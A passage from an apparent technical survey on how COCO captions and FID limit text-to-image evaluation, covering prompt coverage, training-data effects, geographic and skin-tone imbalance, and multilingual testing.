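The caption rules narrowed the prompts further by banning people's names. Chen and colleagues didn't forbid place names, but workers often couldn't have known where a photograph was taken. The rules also didn't forbid copying the words on a sign, but workers were supposed to skip unimportant details, and most kept their captions short. Nearly every picture was a photograph, so workers seldom had reason to mention an art style or describe an impossible scene.

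### What PartiPrompts and DrawBench add

PartiPrompts and DrawBench, the two prompt sets that the developers of Parti and Imagen wrote in 2022, include many of the missing requests.

| Request | PartiPrompts | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| named people or places | "the Beatles crossing Abbey road" | no category of its own |
| written text | a whiteboard with "stack more layers" on it | "A sign that says 'Text to Image'." |
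| art style | "a painting of a fox in the style of starry night" | "A medieval painting of the wifi not working." |
| imagined scene | "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave" | "A horse riding an astronaut." |
| long description | 67 words describing Van Gogh's *Starry Night* | dictionary-style definitions of objects |

The 67-word description is more than six times as long as the average COCO caption. Some PartiPrompts are a single word, such as "happiness", which no COCO worker could have submitted.

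Yu and colleagues gave each of their 1,600 prompts one of 12 subject labels and one of 11 labels for what makes it difficult. About a third of the prompts are basic or add only simple detail. Another third test fine detail, or style and format. The rest cover seven harder challenges, including quantity, imagination, and writing and symbols. The subject labels understate how many prompts name an art style, because each prompt has only one. For example, "A painting of street in Paris" is labelled world knowledge rather than art because it contains a proper noun.

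DrawBench has 200 prompts in 11 categories, so a model's result in any one category depends on only about 18 prompts. Some prompts are deliberately odd, such as the rare word "Artophagous" and the misspelling "Tcennis rpacket".

Even so, DrawBench results showed a difference between Imagen's two text encoders that COCO results had not. Saharia and colleagues' raters preferred the version with T5-XXL, a large language model, to the one with CLIP in all 11 categories. The comparison is imperfect because the models that tied on COCO had 300 million parameters, while those the raters judged had a billion. The researchers used the larger models because the smaller ones had done badly on DrawBench.

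Both prompt sets reflect what researchers thought would be difficult or revealing, so they don't show how often people make such requests. Records of actual use are a better source. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) collects 1.8 million different prompts that people gave to Stable Diffusion, along with 14 million resulting images. The paper reports signs of harmful uses such as making misinformation, which usually needs a recognisable person, place or event. COCO captions rarely name any of these. Counting the names, styles and requested text in random samples of DiffusionDB prompts and COCO captions would give a rough idea of how much everyday use a COCO test misses, although Stable Diffusion's users in 2022 may not be typical of people who use image generators now.

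### Captions that an existing picture can satisfy

Yu and colleagues also tested Parti against a program that searched Parti's roughly 4 billion training images and returned the closest match to each prompt. Five raters then compared the retrieved image with Parti's, and the table shows how often a majority preferred Parti's.

| Prompts | Parti looked more realistic | Parti matched the prompt better |
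|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 45.2% | 55.2% |
| PartiPrompts | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Searching for an existing picture worked almost as well as generating a new one on COCO captions, but it often failed on PartiPrompts because no picture in the collection matched the prompt. COCO hardly tests the ability to combine things that nobody has photographed together, which is a large part of what makes an image generator useful.

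The same paper compares Parti's largest model, which has 20 billion parameters, to a 3-billion-parameter version. Their COCO FIDs are 7.23 and 8.10, respectively. On PartiPrompts, raters thought the larger model matched the prompt better 62.7% of the time. Its lead was largest on writing, unusual perspectives and imagined scenes, which are rare in COCO. The two models tied on fruit, vegetables and plants. But the larger model had a clear lead on vehicles, even though they are common in COCO. The vehicle prompts in PartiPrompts describe less familiar events, such as a truck and its trailer jumping over a row of motorcycles.

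### How training images change the score

The retrieval program's results also show how strongly FID depends on where images come from. Its FID was 6.82 when it searched COCO's training photographs and 17.97 when it searched Parti's training images. The search method and captions were the same, and no generator was involved, so flaws in a generator can't explain the gap. Raters found the images retrieved from Parti's training set slightly more realistic than Parti's own, but Parti's FID was far better, at 7.23. Repeated images may account for part of this, since even the search of COCO's photographs returned only 17,782 different pictures for 30,000 captions.

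Training on a dataset's own pictures can also give a weaker model the better score. Yu and colleagues tested Parti on the longer descriptions of COCO photographs from Localized Narratives. Parti, which had not trained on this data, had an FID of 15.97, while XMC-GAN, an older model that had, scored a better 14.12. But Yu and colleagues compared the images by eye and thought Parti's were much better, and they warn against relying on FID alone.

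People rating realism can also penalise a difference in style. Raters comparing the two models on ordinary COCO captions found Parti's image more realistic 91.7% of the time. In most of the exceptions, Parti had produced an illustration or cartoon. These pictures generally fitted their captions, which don't specify a photograph.

#### Long captions and artistic images

Hsu and colleagues suggest that long training captions and stylised images raised their models' COCO FIDs, but they didn't test this. About 27 million of their 36 million training pairs have long captions, and another 4.3 million come from JourneyDB, the source of the stylised images.

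Their scores of 19.34 and 18.74 offer weak support. Going from 218 million to 554 million parameters lowered the FID by only 0.60, whereas going from 350 million to 750 million lowered Parti's by 3.39. Something other than size apparently limited the scores. It may have been the training data, but strong guidance or short training could also explain it.

#### Fine-tuning on synthetic images

*CoRe* provides better evidence because it reports the same scores before and after a change in training data. The team trained a model on CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, then fine-tuned it on about 120,000 images made by other AI systems. The table includes a second FID, computed from CC12M images and their original web captions. DPG-Bench uses long prompts and is scored out of 100.

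| Training | COCO FID | CC12M FID | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 10.20 | 4.37 | 0.448 | 73.49 |
| whole model, synthetic images | 28.33 | 13.28 | 0.732 | 79.25 |
| generating networks only, synthetic images | 29.40 | 13.24 | 0.696 | 78.10 |
| image generator only, synthetic images, 512 pixels | 31.81 | 15.27 | 0.806 | 79.29 |
| whole model, half synthetic and half CC12M, 512 pixels | 25.13 | 5.22 | 0.748 | 78.26 |

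Fine-tuning made the scores for following prompts much better but the COCO FID much worse. MiniT2I-B/16's COCO FID also got much worse after fine-tuning on the same images.

*CoRe* attributes the rise in FID to the model adopting the style of the synthetic images. That seems right, since the FID on CC12M rose too. But image quality may also have dropped despite the higher scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, because those benchmarks check what is in a picture, not whether it looks real.

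The gain on GenEval is probably somewhat inflated, because the synthetic set has captions equivalent to 22 of GenEval's 553 prompts, five of them word for word, and a few thousand more that follow GenEval's template. The set contains no DPG-Bench prompts, so the gain of about 5 points on that benchmark is stronger evidence that the model learned to follow prompts better.

Fine-tuning the whole model damaged its ability to classify and caption images. Its accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures without specific training fell from 50.9% to 33.0%, and its captions got worse. Training only the image generator avoided this, so the poor COCO FID doesn't depend on damage to the rest of the model.

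In the last row of the table, mixing CC12M images back into the training almost restored the CC12M FID but left the COCO FID at 25.13. One possible reason is the form of the captions. More than a third of the synthetic set's captions have 12 tokens or fewer, so the model may have learned to produce synthetic-looking pictures from short, plain captions, while still producing images closer to web photographs from CC12M's web captions. If so, the model can still make realistic photographs but doesn't do so by default when given a COCO caption.

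Testers can check whether a model's default style is hurting its score by generating a second set of images with "a photo of" before each caption. If FID falls sharply, the default style caused much of the problem. Testers need to report the second score separately, because published COCO scores normally use the captions unchanged. The worse score is still relevant to anyone who wants photographs from short prompts, since it reflects the model's default style.

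### Comparing models trained on the same data

Researchers can reply that a narrow test is good enough for comparing methods. If two models learn from the same images and captions, neither has an advantage from training data that resembles COCO. The captions and photographs also stay the same from year to year, so a laboratory can repeat an old comparison. The controlled experiments in *CoRe* support this reply when the differences are large. All three models in this table trained on the same data:

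| Model | COCO FID | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 10.10 | 0.461 | 74.43 |
| representations frozen before learning to generate | 12.44 | 0.400 | 70.12 |
| no training to match images with captions | 23.20 | 0.193 | 45.31 |

COCO FID ranks the methods in the same order as the two tests of prompt following, so a researcher who had run only the COCO test would have chosen the same method.

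Smaller differences in COCO FID are less informative. The team also varied the weight that training gave to matching images with captions. At four times the weight used in the full method, COCO FID was almost the same at 10.17, but GenEval, which measures how well a model follows prompts, fell to 0.427.

The comparison is also less reliable when models use parts that others trained on different data. In another experiment, *CoRe* trained the same image generator on the same pictures but in different feature spaces. With *CoRe*'s own features, learned from CC12M, the generator had the best COCO FID of the group, 11.68, and a GenEval score of 0.355. With features from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, its FID was worse, at 13.80, but its GenEval score was higher, at 0.456. A researcher using COCO FID alone would have picked the first version, even though the second was clearly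 better at following simple prompts.

Same-data comparisons therefore justify using COCO to choose between methods for drawing everyday scenes. The higher-scoring model may not be better at rendering text, named landmarks or art styles, because both models could fail completely at these without any effect on their COCO scores. A developer who cares about such requests can run the relevant PartiPrompts on both models and have people compare the results.

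## Places and people that COCO underrepresents

Most of COCO's photographs come from North America and Europe, and most of the people in them have light skin. The captions rarely mention a place or anyone's skin colour, so a model can follow them perfectly while drawing mostly American streets and white people. The reference photographs have a similar bias, so a realism score hardly penalises the model for it.

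### Where the photographs come from

COCO's files don't record where each photograph was taken. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, asked Flickr for the locations and mapped those it could supply. The map showed that COCO severely undersamples Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations.

The paper doesn't give the share of COCO images from each country or the number that had a location on Flickr. Nobody seems to have published those shares since, so the maps are still the main evidence. The maps cover only part of the dataset, and the images with locations may not be typical of the rest.

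*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name that searches image datasets for imbalances. For COCO, the team combined Flickr's locations with labels of people's skin colour. Among the images with a location, 85.5% of those showing lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of those showing darker-skinned people came from North America and Europe. COCO has about nine times as many images of lighter-skinned people, so if Flickr located both groups' images equally often, the two continents supply roughly 83% of the combined total, although only about a sixth of the world's people live there.

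Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, describe COCO's geography as nearly identical to ImageNet's but give no country figures for COCO. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, found that about 45% of the ImageNet images they could locate came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Nearly half of COCO's images may therefore also come from the United States, but this is a guess.

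Much of the imbalance was already present on Flickr. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 4.2 million geotagged images from YFCC100M, a collection of photographs published on Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Only 12.1% of these images came from Asia, where more than half of the world's people live, while 4.2% came from South America and 1.6% from Africa. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) compared countries with similar populations. Searching by country name, they found 129,518 geotagged images for Switzerland and 7,303 for Sierra Leone. Even a random sample of Flickr would therefore have contained very few African scenes.

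### What English search words leave out

COCO's creators searched Flickr with English words, and DeVries and colleagues argue that this narrowed the collection further. If a photographer in Delhi tags a picture of a bicycle only in Hindi, a search for "bicycle" won't find it. Some clothes, household items and festivals have no English name, so a list of English search terms would leave them out.

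Even an exact translation of a search term can bring up different pictures. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and the results looked visibly different. They print only a few pictures from each search, so the comparison illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

The choice of objects matters too. Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures from their own communities for a list of labels, and the participants had trouble with American ones such as "infielder", a baseball position. They would probably have had the same trouble with COCO's "baseball glove" category.

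How much of the imbalance comes from language is unclear. Naggita and colleagues found that an African country's number of geotagged Flickr images rose with its population and internet use but had no meaningful relationship with its official languages. However, they searched for country names, which are similar in many languages, so this was a weak test of whether language matters.

Data from the wider web suggest a larger effect. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied web images whose captions name or imply a place. South American countries accounted for 1.8% of such captions in a large English collection and 26.4% in its Spanish counterpart. The most likely explanation for COCO is that Flickr had few photographs from poorer countries and English searches missed some of them.

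Visitors may also have taken many of the pictures that do come from these countries. In a sample of 2,000 located images from Sierra Leone, Naggita and colleagues found about 2.7 times as many by foreigners as by locals, while in Switzerland locals had taken more. Wang and colleagues, using REVISE on YFCC100M, estimated that visitors took most of the pictures for about 47% of the countries in that collection. They found no notable differences in appearance between locals' and visitors' photographs, so it isn't clear that who took the pictures changes what they show. Neither group measured this on COCO.

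### Who appears in the photographs

The best evidence on people comes from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, by Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021). They selected everyone in the 2014 validation set whose bounding box (the rectangle drawn around a person) covered at least 5,500 pixels, or about 74 by 74. This gave them 28,315 people in 15,762 images.

Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each person. They chose one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest, and marked the person as male or female. They could answer "unsure" to either question. The researchers used the majority answer and grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

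By these labels, 61.0% of the people were lighter-skinned and 8.1% darker-skinned, and the rest had no clear label. Men made up 47.4% and women 23.7%. Zhao and colleagues also labelled each image as a whole, usually by its largest person, and only 226 of the 15,762 images were of darker-skinned women.

These labels record how strangers perceived someone in a photograph, which may differ from how that person identifies. Skin colour is an imperfect stand-in for race, and the gender question allowed only two answers. Grouping the skin types also makes COCO look more varied than the full scale does, because the two darkest types together account for 3.6% of people.

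The workers were 77.1% white, which could have affected their answers. But Zhao and colleagues found that pairs of workers from different racial groups disagreed about skin colour no more than pairs from the same group. The size cutoff may be a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues found with REVISE that darker-skinned people in COCO tend to appear smaller and further from the centre of the picture, so the cutoff may have excluded them more often.

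Lighter-skinned people also appear more often in homes and with furniture, while darker-skinned people appear more often in outdoor transport scenes and with vehicles. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appear with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, a higher ratio than in the dataset as a whole. A COCO test therefore includes very few pictures of darker-skinned people at home, even though home scenes are common in the dataset.

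#### When captions mention race

Zhao and colleagues searched the training captions for words such as "white", "Black" and "Asian", and checked ambiguous matches by hand. They estimate that caption writers mentioned race for 0.03% of people who appeared white and 0.54% of people who appeared Black, a rate 18 times as high. The estimate assumes that the training photographs show the same mix of people as the validation photographs. In about a quarter of the captions that called someone white, the writer also mentioned a person of another race. The writers apparently treated white as the default and mentioned it mainly for contrast.

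Both rates are tiny, so nearly all COCO prompts leave a person's race to the model. A caption such as "a woman holding an umbrella" fits a woman of any race, so a model that always draws a white woman will still match it.

FID doesn't correct this, because it compares the generated images with COCO's mix of people. Of the COCO images with a clear skin label, about 10% are of darker-skinned people. Suppose one model never generates darker-skinned people and another generates them half the time. The first is 10 percentage points from COCO's mix and the second is 40, so if the models are otherwise equal, the first will get the better FID score.

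A tester should also check the captions for offensive language before using them. Zhao and colleagues compared the training captions with a list of profane words and found 1,691 matches, in 0.40% of captions. The matches included racist, sexist and homophobic terms. At the same rate, about 120 of 30,000 validation prompts would contain a word on the list, though some uses may be harmless. Removing such captions is reasonable if the tester publishes which ones were removed.

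### How little a small group changes the score

The 226 images of darker-skinned women make up 0.56% of the 40,504 validation photographs. A random sample of 30,000 would include about 167 of them, and a human evaluation with 200 captions would include about one. The true number of images showing darker-skinned women is probably somewhat higher, because many people in COCO have no label.

A simplified calculation shows what happens to FID if a model draws such a group badly. Take a single feature with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in the real photographs. The model reproduces it correctly except in a share $p$ of its images, where every value is too high by $d$. The mean of all the generated images is then $pd$. Their variance (the square of the spread) is the original 1 plus an extra amount caused by the gap between the faulty images and the rest:

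$$\mu = pd, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 + p(1-p)d^2$$

The one-feature formula for FID then gives

$$\text{FID} = (pd)^2 + \left(\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)d^2} - 1\right)^2$$

For the 226 images, $p$ is 0.0056. If the model is off by 3 units on these images, a large error when the normal spread is 1, the first term is about 0.0003 and the second about 0.0006, so the group adds about 0.0009 to FID. If every image were off by 3 units, FID would be 9, about 10,000 times as much.

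When $p$ is small, the square root is close to $1 + pd^2/2$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{FID} \approx p^2\left(d^2 + \frac{d^4}{4}\right)$$

The effect on the score therefore shrinks with roughly the square of the group's share, so halving the share cuts the effect to about a quarter. The table shows the full formula's results for the same 3-unit error in groups of different sizes, using Zhao and colleagues' image labels.

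| Images the model gets wrong | Share of validation set | Added FID |
|---|---|---|
| darker-skinned women | 0.56% | 0.0009 |
| all darker-skinned people | 2.7% | 0.019 |
| all lighter-skinned people | 25% | 0.98 |
| every image | 100% | 9 |

The same fault worsens a model's COCO FID about 50 times as much when it affects lighter-skinned people as when it affects darker-skinned people. A developer trying to lower COCO FID therefore has much more reason to fix the fault for lighter-skinned people.

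This example is only an illustration, because real FID uses 2,048 features and real errors vary from image to image. The square rule also holds less well when errors are extreme. With an error of 30 units, the 226 images would add about 2.1, compared with 900 if every image had that error. So a model that produced blank pictures for the group would be easier to detect than one that produced distorted faces.

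For moderate errors, though, the proportions are a useful guide. A fault that would raise a real COCO FID by 100 points if it affected every image would add about 0.01 if it affected only the 226 images. That is less than the 0.03-point difference between two training runs of one model in *Ambient Dataloops*.

Leaving the group out altogether changes the score just as little. Suppose the group's real photographs are 3 units away from the others and the model never generates anything like them. The shifted mean and extra spread are then in the real images instead of the generated ones, and the formula gives the same 0.0009.

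Scores that average over images are slightly more sensitive, because the effect is proportional to the group's share rather than to the square of that share. But if raters gave the 226 images one point less on a five-point scale, the average over the validation set would fall by only 0.006, far too little to notice in a study of a few hundred captions. And 226 photographs are far too few to compute a reliable FID for the group alone.

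*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) measures how similar the generated images of each racial group are to one another. With all three generators studied, images classified as showing Black people were more alike than those of other groups, and faces with darker skin were more alike than faces with lighter skin. The paper treats this sameness as a possible sign of stereotyping. A COCO test could easily miss it, because the test has too few photographs of Black people and people with darker skin for the missing variety to affect FID much.

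### Why COCO is unlikely to reveal gaps in training data

The web images that generators learn from have a similar skew. Basu and colleagues studied three large public collections with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, they sampled up to a million captions per collection. A language model picked out place names and matched them to countries using a geographical database. A second program removed pictures where the subject wasn't visible.

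The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the located samples, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. The three collections shared 12 of their 15 most common countries. The correlation between a country's share and the size of its economy was 0.82.

These figures cover less than half of the captions, because 55% to 58% name no place. In Re-LAION2B-en, 83% of the kitchen captions name no place, compared with 20% of the flag captions. The images without a named place could come from a different mix of countries. The true American share might be even higher, since people often leave out a place that seems obvious to them.

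Basu and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on an earlier version of the first collection. They named a country in each prompt and generated 250 images for every pairing of subject and country. The images were moderately realistic but covered very little of the variety in real photographs. Cars in India, for example, tended to look old and dilapidated, while the real photographs showed many kinds of car. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the short prompts may explain part of the lack of variety.

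A tester could see the problem with the cars only by prompting for a car in India, and COCO captions almost never include that detail. The caption for a photograph of a Nairobi street may mention only cars driving past shops. If the model generates a Chicago street instead, the image will still match the caption and resemble most of COCO's other street photographs.

Even if captions did name places, an average score over COCO would give little weight to the regions where a model is weakest. A model tends to be weakest on regions with few training images, and COCO has few test images from most of those regions. The table shows the effect for two hypothetical models, using the rough estimate that 83% of COCO's images come from North America and Europe.

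| Share of images that are right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| scenes in North America and Europe | 90% | 86% |
| scenes elsewhere | 60% | 75% |
| average, weighted like COCO | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| average, weighted by population | 65.1% | 76.9% |

Model A scores slightly higher than Model B under COCO's weighting, but far lower when the results are weighted by population. A developer who used the COCO average to choose between two sets of training data would pick the one that works worse for most of the world.

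Something similar has happened with real models, though these matched images with texts rather than generating images. Pouget and colleagues trained some on web images with English captions and others on images from the whole web, with the captions translated into English. On COCO, the English-only models found the right photograph for a caption 42.9% of the time and the global models 37.8%. But the global models were better at naming landmarks around the world, by 49.5% to 43.8%, and did better on three other geographically varied tests.

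Pouget and colleagues also found a way to avoid the trade-off. Models trained first on the global data and then briefly on English data could match the English-only models on COCO while doing better on the varied tests. Two models with the same COCO result can therefore differ greatly in how much they have learned about the world.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a similar result from adding training data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They compared training on 10 billion image–text pairs, repeated ten times, with training on 100 billion different pairs. The larger collection brought no significant improvement on COCO and other established tests, but it raised the largest model's accuracy from 40.9% to 46.3% at identifying which country a household photograph came from.

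These results also cast doubt on the networks that score generated images. Pouget and colleagues describe a model trained only on English captions that mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. CLIP's training data was also mostly English. If CLIP makes similar mistakes, CLIPScore could give an accurate picture of the Milad Tower a low score. A COCO test would not expose this fault either, because COCO's captions rarely name landmarks.

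## English captions and testing in other languages

COCO's captions are all in English, so a standard test can't show whether a model that draws a good bus for an English prompt would also draw one for a Hindi prompt. Some researchers have translated the captions into other languages, while others have asked speakers of other languages to write new captions for the photographs.

### Translated captions and newly written ones

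A correctly translated caption describes the same picture, so a harder request can't explain why a model draws "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building" correctly in English but not in Danish. In *PaMuk-Bench*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,000 COCO captions and the 200 DrawBench prompts into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. People reviewed every Romanian translation. For the other languages, three programs translated each prompt from both English and Romanian, and the team accepted a wording without review if at least three of the six results were identical. This reduced reviewing by 29% for Italian but only 9% for Hindi.

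Under the guidelines, reviewers were to follow the English text rather than the photograph, and to put faithful translation above natural phrasing. This keeps the prompts comparable across languages, but it also means that a Hindi prompt describes what an English speaker chose to mention.

Newly written captions avoid this. For *STAIR Captions* (Yoshikawa, Shigeto and Takeuchi, 2017), about 2,100 workers wrote 820,310 Japanese captions, five for each photograph in COCO's 2014 release of 164,062, without referring to the English ones. The public part covers every training and validation photograph, so a tester can run FID-30K in Japanese.

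The Japanese captions also read more naturally than machine translations did at the time. Google Translate turned "a bunch of food" into a literal bundle of food, and translated "double decker bus" word for word into a phrase Japanese speakers wouldn't use. Translation programs have improved much since 2017, so this is now a weaker reason to write new captions.

COCO-CN falls between the two methods. Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *COCO-CN for Cross-Lingual Image Tagging, Captioning and Retrieval*, collected 27,218 Chinese sentences for 20,342 COCO photographs. Annotators could write freely or edit one of five machine-translated COCO captions that a program had chosen to suit the photograph. The set has too few photographs for FID-30K.

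When people write new captions in another language instead of translating the English ones, the prompts no longer match across languages. One English caption in COCO reads "man is flying a kite in a field", while the Chinese caption for the same photograph places the man on grass by a river. Another English caption mentions zebras, while the Chinese one mentions only a herd of wild animals, so a picture of antelopes would match the Chinese caption but not the English one. *A Corpus for English-Japanese Multimodal Neural Machine Translation with Comparable Sentences* (2020) therefore calls STAIR's and COCO's captions comparable rather than parallel. They are better suited to comparing several models in Japanese than to comparing one model's results in Japanese and English.

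Both methods keep COCO's photographs, so a Hindi score on COCO measures how well a model handles Hindi captions of mostly Western scenes. The dataset includes baseball gloves and parking meters but few Indian kitchens, so the score can't show whether a model can generate the things Hindi speakers most often ask for.

The photographs also make FID hard to interpret. Suppose a model given a Hindi caption about a kitchen generates an image of a typical Indian kitchen. The image fits the caption and may be exactly what the user wanted, but it looks less like COCO's kitchens than an American kitchen would. A higher FID for Hindi prompts could therefore mean worse images or more suitable ones.

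### HEIM's results from 2023

For HEIM, their 2023 comparison of 26 models, Lee and colleagues put COCO captions into Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. The images matched the captions less well for the vast majority of models. DALL-E 2 had the best human ratings in English, and its results in the other languages varied widely:

| Prompt language | DALL-E 2's match to the caption, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| English | 4.44 |
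| Spanish | 4.28 |
| Chinese | 3.90 |
| Hindi | 1.80 |

Bad translations could explain the Spanish drop but not the Hindi one. If a wrong translation lowers an image's score by 3 points, errors in about 5% of the captions would account for the whole Spanish drop, while the Hindi drop would require errors in 88% of them.

The best model in English was not the best in every language. CogView2, which ranked second to last at matching English captions, did better with Chinese prompts than with English ones. GigaGAN and the DeepFloyd-IF models seemed to handle Hindi where DALL-E 2 failed. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

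### Newer models

Recent results show smaller gaps, at least for Chinese. *WeGenBench* (2026) found that every model it tested scored lower on matching Chinese prompts than English ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points on average. Most were slightly better at writing Chinese characters in an image than English words, probably because the Chinese texts in the test were shorter. Other AI models scored the images, so errors in their scoring could account for part of the gap.

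A small gap can still change a ranking. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models in English and Chinese. With English prompts, GPT Image 1.5 scored 60.4 and Nano Banana 2.0 scored 59.6, but with Chinese prompts Nano Banana 2.0 scored higher. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked fourth for fashion styling with English prompts and ninth with Chinese ones.

Chinese has far more training data than most languages, so these results may not carry over to others. In *NeoBabel*, Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) translated GenEval into Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. Their NeoBabel model averaged 0.75 across these languages and English, against 0.64 for the next best, BLIP3-o 8B. The comparison favours NeoBabel, because the team trained it on exactly these six languages. GenEval is useful for multilingual testing because its detector checks images for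 the required objects without processing the prompt, so a scoring model's weakness in Hindi, for example, can't lower the result.

Many systems translate non-English prompts into English before generating an image. Derakhshani and colleagues object that this is slower and loses meaning. Their example is the Dutch word "gezellig", which combines cosiness, good company and belonging and has no English equivalent. They report that their model, NeoBabel, handles prompts 2.8 times as fast as a translate-first system and uses 59% less memory.

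The objection that translation loses meaning hardly applies to COCO captions. A caption describing a bus beside a tall building loses nothing in translation, and translated COCO captions were originally written in English anyway. A system that translates prompts into English before generating images should therefore do well on a COCO test translated into Dutch, even if it does badly on prompts that Dutch speakers would write themselves.

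On PaMuk-Bench's tasks, which include image generation, models did significantly worse in other languages than in English, but Gheorghe and colleagues closed most of the gap by fine-tuning them. The fine-tuned models have trained on translated COCO captions, however, so their results are no longer zero-shot.

### How the prompt language changes the images

A text-to-image model can produce images that match a caption but differ depending on the caption's language. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) studied this effect in *SoS* and call it surface over semantics, where the surface is a prompt's language and script and the semantics is its meaning. For example, a Finnish prompt for a photo of a German man might produce a man who looks German, as requested, or Finnish, like the language.

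The researchers wrote simple English prompts for a person, man or woman from each of 171 cultural groups. Native speakers translated them into 13 other languages, and seven models generated the images. Each image gets a score based on its CLIP features $e$:

$$\text{SoS} = \cos(e, m) - \cos(e, s)$$

In the example, $m$ is the average of the features of all images for prompts about Germans, and $s$ is the average for all images from Finnish prompts. If the image's similarity is 0.70 to $m$ and 0.75 to $s$, the score is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05. A negative score means the language had more influence than the meaning.

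Six of the seven models had negative averages, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion, which its developers had trained on nine languages, averaged 0.05. Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. However, they define strong as the lowest quarter of the 98 combinations of model and language, so about 25 combinations would count as strong however well the models did.

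The contents of the images are better evidence. Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of images from Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests. Kandinsky 3 often drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes for several languages it hadn't learned well. When Chinese prompts asked only for a person, almost a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's images had descriptions that mentioned blood. A smaller test with houses gave similar scores, so the effect isn't limited to people.

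COCO captions rarely name a country and leave much more of the image unspecified than these prompts do. Given a Finnish version of a caption about a man beside a bench, a model could set the scene in a snowy forest, and the image would still match the caption. To detect this, a tester can compare the images from the two languages with each other. Derakhshani and colleagues do so with a score called cross-lingual consistency, which measures how similar the images are in the feature spaces of DINOv2 and a version of CLIP.

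The newest models in Holtermann and colleagues' study, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, date from 2024. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six newer systems, including FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4.0, for a different effect. Its 960 prompts describe a social situation without saying how people behave, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. An image for that prompt might show the teacher lecturing from the front or leaning in to listen to a student. AI judges decided which values each image showed on six scales from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as hierarchy against equality.

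All six systems tended towards the same values, including equality, individual autonomy and enjoyment. Switching from English to Chinese did not reverse any system's tendency on any scale. Adding "Set the scene in China" had a larger effect, but mostly strengthened or weakened the tendencies without reversing them. Tests of three commercial systems in Hindi and Thai gave similar results.

This doesn't contradict Holtermann and colleagues. A Chinese prompt could move a classroom from Chicago to Shanghai and still show the teacher leaning in to listen. The evidence on values is also less certain, because Lyu and colleagues checked the judges against people on only 60 images, where they agreed on 84% of decisions. The result suggests that translating COCO captions is a poor way to test how a model portrays another society, and naming the country in the prompt should reveal more.

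### Three sources of error

In a multilingual test, someone translates the captions, a model generates images from them, and a scorer compares the images with the text. A low score in Hindi, for example, may come from any of these steps.

#### The translation

CoCo-CroLa shows what happens when nobody checks the translations. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, designed it to test 193 nouns in seven languages with prompts such as "a photograph of a dog". A model generates $n$ images for each noun in each language, and a program averages the similarity of every English-prompted image to every image from the other language:

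$$X = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the CLIP features of images from the English prompt and the other prompt, respectively. The table gives the averages over all nouns for three models.

| Prompt language | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
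| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Japanese | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Indonesian | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Hebrew | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The English row compares English-prompted images with one another, so it measures how similar a model's images are. A model's scores in other languages make sense only relative to its English score. Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2 have almost the same Spanish score, but that score is 71% of Stable Diffusion 2's English score and 90% of DALL-E 2's.

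Saxon and Wang produced the word list automatically, using several commercial translation programs and a multilingual dictionary database. In *Lost in Translation?*, Saxon, Luo and colleagues (2024) had proficient speakers check the translations in three of the languages. The speakers questioned 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. The table shows how some of the corrections changed the scores of AltDiffusion, which was trained on all three languages, and Stable Diffusion 2, which worked best in English.

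| Word | Language | Problem with the original translation | AltDiffusion | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tent | Spanish | usually means "shop" | +0.35 | +0.01 |
| suit | Chinese | means "to be suitable" | +0.32 | −0.06 |
| milk | Japanese | can also mean "breast" | +0.21 | +0.03 |
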